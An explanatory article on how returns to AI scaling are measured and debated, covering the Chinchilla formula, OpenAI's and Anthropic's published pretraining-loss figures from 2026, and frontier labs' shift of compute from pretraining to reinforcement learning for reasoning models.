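# How AI research directions change when returns to scaling decline, and how labs with limited compute choose methods

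## What declining returns to scaling means

Scaling an artificial intelligence model means improving it by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Scaling has been the main way to build better language models since about 2020. These models are neural networks, which are programs with billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts gradually. Each generation has cost far more than the last, so labs repeatedly have to decide whether to spend the next large sum on more scale or on something else. Labs that could never afford that scale have to find other ways to improve their models.

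Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so by this rule its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

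In pretraining, usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but follows instructions poorly. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose answers can be scored and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

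Labs spend most of their research compute budget on work other than the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, defines the final training run as the one that produced the released version of a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The rest includes experiment compute, which is spent on trials and tests before the final run, as well as compute for generating training data and training models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

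### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute. Loss is the average error in predicting held-out text (also called log-perplexity), and lower is better. In terms of compute alone, the usual form is:

L(C) = L_min + a·C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. L_min is the lowest loss a model can reach. It is above zero because many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways, and no model, however large, can reliably predict which one the writer chose.

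The formula has two main sources. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a smooth power of compute, with an exponent of 0.050 and no floor term. They knew that a floor had to exist, but saw no sign that their models were approaching it. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a version with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

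L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The last two terms are penalties, one for a model that is too small and one for too little data. Compute is roughly 6·N·D, so on a fixed budget a larger model means less training data. As the budget grows, the best split shrinks both penalties at the same rate, with exponent b = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. L(C) is the lowest loss a lab can reach with compute C. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits this curve using only the best run at each compute level.

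The exponents 0.05 and 0.154 differ mostly because they describe different quantities. According to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all fits that assume no floor on the loss give about 0.05. The 0.154 exponent describes only the part of the loss above the floor, which shrinks faster than the total.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) writes the Hoffmann fit as a function of compute alone, L(C) = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155). The formula gives these losses at four compute budgets.

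| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Gap above the floor | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.904 | 0.204 | |
| 10^25 | 1.843 | 0.143 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 1.800 | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| 10^27 | 1.770 | 0.070 | 0.030 |

For comparison, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, on the estimate in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap. The step from 10^26 to 10^27 therefore uses a hundred times as much extra compute as the step from 10^24 to 10^25 but gives about half the improvement. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. A thousandfold increase in compute lowers it from 6.7 to 5.9.

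The shape of this curve is better established than its constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots, refitted the same formula, and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. They traced the discrepancy to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early, and the original team confirmed the second problem. Under the refit, the step from 10^26 to 10^27 lowers the loss by about 0.02 instead of 0.03. The gap between the two floors is larger than the combined reduction from the table's first two tenfold steps, so this formula alone can't show that a lab has nearly reached the floor.

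### Three different claims

People use "declining returns" for at least three things, and a good deal of the argument about scaling comes from sliding between them.

**The gain per unit of compute shrinks.** The formula has always predicted this. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) the compute. Forethought called the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". The predictability made them useful, because a company could estimate what a very large run would achieve before paying for it. A small improvement in loss may also be worth a lot. Forethought notes that financial returns could grow much faster than technical measures of quality, in which case spending ten times as much for a 30% smaller gap can be sensible.

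How steep the decline looks depends on the measure. Loss has a floor and a benchmark scored from 0 to 100 has a ceiling, so progress on either must flatten. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that progress on closely related measures need not. Under some simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate on a task is roughly proportional to its loss above the floor, so halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute whether it starts at 10% or 0.1%. Each 90-fold increase in compute therefore gains fewer percentage points than the last but still halves the error rate. *Meek Models*, written a year earlier by three of the same researchers, argued that labs on fixed budgets would eventually catch up with the frontier. The newer paper limits that conclusion to bounded measures and a few that grow very slowly.

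Declining returns could also mean that **real models fall short of the formula**. This would be new information, whereas the formula already predicts shrinking gains. Checking for it requires a prediction made in advance. In the best-known public example, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to much smaller models, some trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code.

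A later model could fall short of its scaling curve for several reasons. Good data may run out, and Kaplan and colleagues found that returns drop off when either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows. The scaling law may also change slope outside the range where researchers fitted it, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model and not a theorem. Or the lab may have used a poor training recipe. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of training text. Chinchilla, with the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Gopher fell well short of what its compute allowed because of its recipe, not because returns to scaling had declined.

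Outsiders can rarely tell these cases apart, because doing so requires both the predicted loss and the achieved loss, and companies seldom publish either. This made the 2024 reports of a pretraining slowdown hard to assess.

Declining returns can mean that scaling has become a worse use of money than some alternative. This can happen even when a model performs exactly as its scaling curve predicts. If every alternative is worse, scaling remains the best use of money even when the curve flattens badly. Dwyer (2026), in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, argues that the central problem is now whether more scale remains an efficient use of finite compute, and no longer merely whether it improves performance. This meaning of declining returns matters most for explaining why labs change direction.

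### The marginal rule

A lab gets the most from a fixed budget by giving each additional unit of compute to whichever use gains most from it, regardless of each method's total gain. A lab may therefore have reason to change direction while an older method still works, if additional compute would produce a larger gain elsewhere.

The move towards reinforcement learning is an example. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses illustrative figures of around $200 million for pretraining a model like GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training. At those figures, tripling post-training compute costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining compute costs an extra $400 million. Epoch AI estimated that by late 2024 tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. A lab in that position should spend its next dollar on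 post-training, even if pretraining is performing exactly as the formula predicts.

The same reasoning determines when the shift should stop. Suppose each tripling of a method's compute adds the same gain, so that spending x on it yields k·ln(x). The gain from the next dollar is then k/x, which falls as spending rises. The lab does best when k/x is equal across its methods, which means spending on each in proportion to its k. If the two stages have the same k, compute should go to post-training until the two budgets match, and then both should grow together. A lab that turns away from pretraining may well return to it later, even if its view of both methods stays the same.

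Some alternatives to scale are ways of getting more out of it, so a lab that pursues them has not given up on scaling. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term compute multiplier for the factor by which a new idea cuts the compute needed for a given result. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that frontier companies regularly find multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of 2 and occasionally of 10. A multiplier of 2 halves the cost of a training run of any size, saving $5 million on a $10 million run and $50 million on a $100 million run. He wrote that companies typically respond by spending more on training, because each dollar now buys a better model.

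The other complication is that nobody knows the marginal gain of a method that hasn't been tried at large scale, and finding out uses experiment compute. Every lab therefore has a backlog of proposed methods that it hasn't tested at that scale. Some of these methods will help only in large tests, and others only in small ones.

### Who tries the alternatives first

When scaling yields less, somebody has to work through the backlog, and there are two plausible accounts of who does.

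In one account, frontier labs (those training at or near the largest scale of their time) should be the first to turn to the backlog as the marginal return on scaling drops, and smaller labs should mostly follow. Frontier labs have the compute to run many tests, and a multiplier saves the most on their large final runs. Denain and Wu argue similarly that a company at the frontier must pay to learn which of many plausible directions work, while a company behind it can pick up the answer from papers, rumours or the leading models' outputs and avoid much of the cost.

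In the other account, compute-limited labs, universities and startups explore new methods first. A lab that cannot afford another tenfold increase in compute loses little by trying something unusual, whereas researchers at a frontier lab have to justify every experiment against a method known to work. On this account, the exploration continues whether or not scaling is slowing, and the frontier labs adopt what succeeds.

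Publication dates are weak evidence of who found a method first, because frontier labs keep many results private. An outside group may publish first on a method that a large lab tested and dropped, or quietly adopted, a year earlier. For example, when DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, drew wide attention in early 2025 for its cheaply trained models, Amodei expected large labs to apply its efficiency innovations soon, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". He also thought that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of US labs, which makes it a doubtful example of a small lab.

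The frontier-first account would have better support if dated evidence, such as internal documents, staff testimony or an early product, showed that a large lab had tested a method before anyone outside published it. Methods that show their value only in very large runs would also support it, since smaller labs could not have found them. The best evidence that smaller labs lead would be a method that worked in small experiments, was made public, and only later appeared in frontier models, ideally with credit and some sign that the frontier lab had not already been using it. Which labs lead may also differ by stage, because different labs can propose a method, test it and prove it at full scale.

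Spending patterns give an indirect check on whether followers can skip experiments. If they can, their final training runs should take a larger share of research compute than a frontier lab's do. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, well above OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's, at 12.3%. Denain and Wu think three companies, with wide error margins, are too few to settle the question.

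## Whether returns to pretraining declined between 2024 and 2026

In November 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to The Information, Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its Claude 3.5 family.

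None of these complaints included a comparison of a model's loss with the loss its scaling curve had predicted, and the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is a poor baseline for judging later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 60 times as much. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 60-fold increase in compute nearly halves the gap between a model's loss and its minimum possible loss, while a tenfold increase reduces the gap by only 30%. A model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute would have looked like a smaller advance even if its training had gone perfectly.

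The labs' releases at the time fitted the reports. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a newsletter article from December 2024, noted that Google had released no new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for "later this year" and then removed the phrase from its website. Smaller models were also overtaking larger ones. Anthropic said its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the older and larger Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks, and Google said its small Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro.

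SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, offered another explanation, writing that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had scaled as it should. It said Anthropic kept the model in-house to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's outputs during training. This is plausible because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a lab that can move most of a large model's ability into a smaller, cheaper one has little reason to sell the large one. But Anthropic would have left the model unreleased whether it had failed or was being used only for training, so the lack of a release doesn't show which account is right.

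### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged $75 per million input tokens for the model, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had early access, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. He found the new model a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July.

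GPT-4.5 also arrived about ten weeks after o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more expensive than o1, which was built on a smaller base, but it scored lower on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, Anthropic's version gives GPT-4.5 137 points and o1 142.5.

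Most people therefore judged GPT-4.5 as a product, and it was poor value next to a reasoning model. That judgment did not show whether its loss was as low as expected for its compute, and outsiders had no figures on that until late 2026.

### The argument that scaling was running out

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the research company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was back in an "age of research". He dated the previous one from 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies had liked scaling, he argued, because more compute and data reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. But pretraining data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He gave no loss figures, and his claim was mainly that new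 ideas had become more promising than further scaling.

Sara Hooker, a former head of research at Cohere who has since co-founded a startup built on the same view, argued in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between a model's size and its performance has become unreliable, because small models keep overtaking much larger ones from a year or two before. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and came out seven months earlier. Hooker attributes this to better data and training techniques, which can substitute for compute. She also argues that scaling laws predict only pretraining loss, while users care about what a model can do.

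Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the training compute, estimated at six FLOPs per parameter per token. Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which doesn't account for data quality, predicts that Falcon would do better, with a loss of 1.88 against 1.95 for Llama. Llama's better performance suggests that improvements in data and training outweighed the fivefold difference in compute.

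An experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) supports Hooker's explanation. They trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public text datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, while better architectures and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. The runs used about two million times less compute than GPT-4's, and the benchmarks were fairly easy, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models.

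Hooker's examples show that size is a poor guide when comparing models from different years, and that a lab that only scales will lose to one that only improves its training recipe. Neither the experiment nor the Llama example shows that the return on scale fell, though. A 180-billion-parameter model trained on Llama 3's data would presumably have beaten the 8-billion one.

Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, reached a similar conclusion in *Meek Models* by projecting the formula forward. Hardware and algorithms improve for everybody, so the effective compute that a fixed budget buys grows each year. By the formula, the losses of a frontier lab at 10^26 FLOP and a lab with a hundredth of that differ by about 0.1. If effective compute grows a thousandfold for both, the difference shrinks to a little under 0.04, although the frontier lab still has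 a hundred times as much compute. The researchers expected this narrowing to happen over the next decade or so.

The projection assumes that the formula holds, so it isn't evidence that scaling has started to underperform. It also assumes that loss is the right measure. In the same example, the smaller lab's loss always stays about twice as far above the floor as the frontier lab's. Under the assumptions of *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, its error rate also stays about twice as high.

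### OpenAI's loss figures

The argument went on largely without data until November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It charts the log-perplexity of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on limits to development based partly on this measure, and published OpenAI's past results as a first step.

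Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens in the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. OpenAI's figures are all below 1, well below the floor of about 1.7 in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. That formula describes general text, whereas code is much more predictable and has a lower floor.

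The chart's main values are as follows. The figures for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5 come from the news report on Anthropic's measurements.

| Base model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 |
| o3 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports more results from the chart. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5, GPT-6.2 was far better, and an unreleased internal model was better still.

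Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the series for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out the internal model. The best fit put the break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

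The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how the line is drawn through the early years. The measure fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while the first line, which falls by 0.022 a year, drops only about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026. The step to GPT-4, completed by March 2023, therefore accounts for that line's whole decline. For nearly three years afterward, the models OpenAI released barely improved on this measure, except for GPT-4.5.

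OpenAI's GPT-4.5 already had a base model with a log-perplexity of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI then went back to releasing models with weaker base models. Part of the steep fall in log-perplexity in early 2026 was therefore a return to a level OpenAI had reached a year earlier. Counting only the best base model to date, log-perplexity fell from 0.876 in February 2025 to 0.76 by November 2026 at the latest. That is at least 0.067 a year, about three times METR's earlier slope, so the decline still accelerated, but less than the early 2026 fall alone suggests.

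This also explains why Raschka and Mowshowitz could read the same chart carefully and disagree. Raschka concludes that pretraining never plateaued, and GPT-4.5 is good evidence for this, since a larger run did give a lower loss. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, which is right for the models most people were using.

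### What caused the bend

OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems automating the work. It says AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thought METR should have given more weight to an ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problems and combined two years of accumulated research in a model code-named Spud in about March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud similarly. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its last successful run had used, so it could make several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is long enough for that,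 since outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest runs take three to four months.

If gw is right, the bend comes mostly from using up a backlog of spare compute and ideas, and the steep slope should ease once that backlog runs out. If AI-driven research is an important cause, the slope could persist or steepen. So far the two explanations fit the data about equally well, because only a few models came after the bend and they span less than a year. OpenAI's account is closer to gw's, though Pachocki thinks AI could set off an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as early as 2027, as it recently has in mathematics.

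The chart doesn't show the return on compute because its horizontal axis is time. Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on that axis. A lab that used 30 times as much compute to get from 0.876 to 0.76 would have the same chart as a lab that used three times as much, but only the second would have evidence of better returns.

### Whether the shape is an artefact

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written sceptically about scaling, worried that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. It could happen in three main ways.

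A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may have distorted the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o and o4-mini use a newer one called o200k, according to OpenAI's model documentation. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. If the newer tokenizer cuts the same file into 2% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the file as well as GPT-4 will have a log-perplexity about 2% higher, or 0.93 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and makes the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. Correcting for it would lower the sevenfold ratio. The change would not create a bend in February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again at about that time.

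The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so each score is less certain. But every model predicts the same files, and an unusually hard file raises all the scores together, so differences between models are more reliable than the scores themselves. A gap of 0.002, such as the one between GPT-4o and o3, is probably noise, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 0.1.

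Measuring loss on code is a more serious problem, because a lab can lower that loss by putting more code in the training data, without making the model better at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the mix as an example of the unglamorous work that produces pretraining gains. OpenAI acknowledges that, given what GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on, their loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability. If OpenAI sharply increased the share of code in the training data for its 2026 models, some of the steep fall in loss would reflect that change.

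The best outside check comes from Microsoft. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same held-out code, using the same tokenizer, and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said this was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's score is also well below GPT-4.5's 0.876, so the fall is unlikely to be a quirk of OpenAI's training. However, Microsoft may also have shifted its data towards code, and it is unusually close to OpenAI.

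Suleyman suggested that labs report bits per byte in future, which would let labs with different tokenizers compare results directly if they used the same test data. The conversion divides the log-perplexity by the natural logarithm of 2, to get bits, and then by the average number of bytes per token. At four bytes per token, a log-perplexity of 0.819 is about 0.30 bits per byte.

### Anthropic's measurements

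In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded to Pachocki. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve, which also falls over time.

According to IT之家, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Anthropic released these models between June 2024 and February 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was also flat. Two labs with separate data and research teams were therefore improving their products without improving the base model much. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes the same pattern in OpenAI's models, where o3 far outscored GPT-4o at about the same loss.

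Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took much less. Four years after GPT-4, most of these models therefore used less than five times its compute. Anthropic's gains in that period can't have come mainly from bigger runs. Much of the improvement must have come from compute multipliers and post-training, but Kaplan's figures don't separate the two.

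Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a limit also calls for caution in using it as evidence. Reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's capability without changing its pretraining loss, so a flat loss curve does not mean that the lab has stopped making progress. He also expects labs to find ways to game the number once it becomes a target. OpenAI's historical figures are less likely to have been gamed, since its researchers were using them to guide their own work and had no limit to stay under.

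### Which kind of decline the evidence supports

The figures do not show whether each extra unit of compute yields a smaller improvement, because no lab has published loss against compute for its recent models. The formula predicts these diminishing returns in every year, including 2026. Under the formula, loss could still fall faster over time if growth in compute or research progress sped up enough.

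It is easier to check whether real models fell short of their curves, at least for GPT-4.5. If the formula's exponent of 0.155 applies to OpenAI's code, the compute increase that would explain a given fall in loss depends on the floor, which OpenAI says it does not know. The results below use three guesses at the floor.

| Assumed floor | Compute increase implied by GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Compute increase implied by GPT-4.5 to 0.76 |
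|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 11 times |
| 0.6 | 2.1 times | 34 times |

On any of these guesses, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by no more than about what a doubling of compute should have achieved. Karpathy estimated that it used ten times the compute, so it appears to have fallen well short of what the formula predicts. A tenfold increase would fit the formula only if the floor were about 0.80, and OpenAI has since trained models to losses well below that. The test is rough because the exponent comes from general text, and correcting GPT-4's figure for the tokenizer would make GPT-4.5 look better. But the result agrees with the Orion reports and with gw's account of failed scale-ups, and it is the best public evidence that something went wrong with pretraining at OpenAI in 2024. The loss later fell to 0.76, which shows that the floor was not the obstacle. For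 Anthropic, the only claim about how a large run of that period performed comes from SemiAnalysis, which reported that it performed well. For Google, the only evidence is the press report.

The best-supported claim is that, from about September 2024 until the end of 2025, more pretraining had become a worse use of money than reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. Over the same period, the loss of OpenAI's and Anthropic's main base models hardly changed.

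By 2026, returns to pretraining were no longer clearly declining. OpenAI was again getting large gains from pretraining, which it credits mostly to long-term investments. It must therefore have kept funding pretraining research through the years when its released models showed almost no benefit from it.

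## How frontier labs moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning

While the pretraining loss of its released models stayed flat, OpenAI put a growing share of its training compute into reinforcement learning. OpenAI traces this use of reinforcement learning to GPT-4, which pretraining had made good at using a chain of thought, the written working before an answer. OpenAI then set out to train that ability directly. The method did not begin as a response to Orion's disappointing results, since OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the press reported them.

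### How labs train a reasoning model

In the usual recipe, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes it, developers first train a base model on long written-out solutions so that it begins to work through problems at length. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

The reinforcement learning is a loop. The model receives a problem, for example one from a maths competition, and writes many separate attempts at it, called rollouts. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and scores it 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version, each attempt pushes the parameters in proportion to

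(score − average score) × ∇ log p(attempt)

Here p(attempt) is the probability that the model writes exactly that attempt, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt has a weight of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has a weight of −0.25 and becomes less likely. The updated model then tries the next problem.

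This loop strengthens any habit that appears more often in correct attempts, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Writing out more steps is another such habit, which is why reasoning models produce far more text per question than the base models they came from.

The model learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all succeed or all fail, because every attempt then has zero weight. Hard problems therefore take a lot of compute. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and needs 256 attempts to raise that chance to 92%.

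Good problems are also scarce. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis report, Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, whereas people have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. They give the example of SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks that started from about 450,000 code changes proposed to 30,000 software projects. A change becomes a task only if it makes at least one of the project's failing tests pass and breaks nothing else. Only 21,336 tasks, under 5%, survived the filtering. Labs also pay outside companies about $20,000 each for copies of websites that models can practice on, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

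### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until late 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimated that the new reasoning techniques let a lab get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

| Method | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
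| Reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

Post-training uses the same amount of compute in both rows, so the saving comes entirely from the smaller base model. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. The figure also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was nearly doubling, to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even if its final run was cheaper.

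The saving alone doesn't explain the choice. If reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining at any size, then applying it to GPT-4.5 should have produced the equivalent of a roughly $2 billion pretraining run for a few million dollars more. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could not yet do this. Reasoning training needed a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes more compute on a larger model because the model has to generate the rollouts. It also needed more high-quality tasks than OpenAI had. OpenAI was under pressure, too, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

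Memory limits probably made large models even harder to train with reinforcement learning. The standard eight-chip servers of early 2025 held roughly 1 to 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, which is tight for a model of GPT-4.5's likely size writing long answers. Racks with about ten times as much memory were only starting to arrive.

OpenAI could also have trained a much larger base model, but a shortage of chips weighed against it. To keep up the pattern of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late-2025 article in the AI publication Transformer. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would have tied up at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs that OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Another estimate is that OpenAI used 44% of its compute to run models for users.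 On those figures, a three-month run would have left about 80,000 GPUs for all of the company's experiments.

If pretraining had stopped working, more chips would not bring it back. If OpenAI instead lacked chips and reinforcement learning temporarily gave larger gains for the same compute, it should have returned to larger base models once it had more chips and that advantage shrank. Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer at OpenAI, held the second view. He wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same gain.

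### How far OpenAI got on one base model

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from post-training. Kaplan's figures, as IT之家 reports them, are consistent with this account.

| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
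| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while pretraining loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o, despite its much larger pretraining run. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base, since OpenAI could have trained two similar base models that predict code equally well. The report of a shared base is also less certain for the later GPT-5 models, because some outside analysts suspect that GPT-5.2 had a newer and somewhat larger base, although its loss was still close to GPT-4's. The evidence for a shared base is strongest for o1 and o3, which account for most of the gain in the table.

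Other frontier labs moved less compute. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google got significant gains from larger pretraining runs during the same period. They estimate that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than 5% of its pretraining compute, and that the share for Alibaba's Qwen team was about 5% in January 2026. OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning more than the others, partly because it was having trouble with pretraining.

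### How poorly reinforcement learning scales

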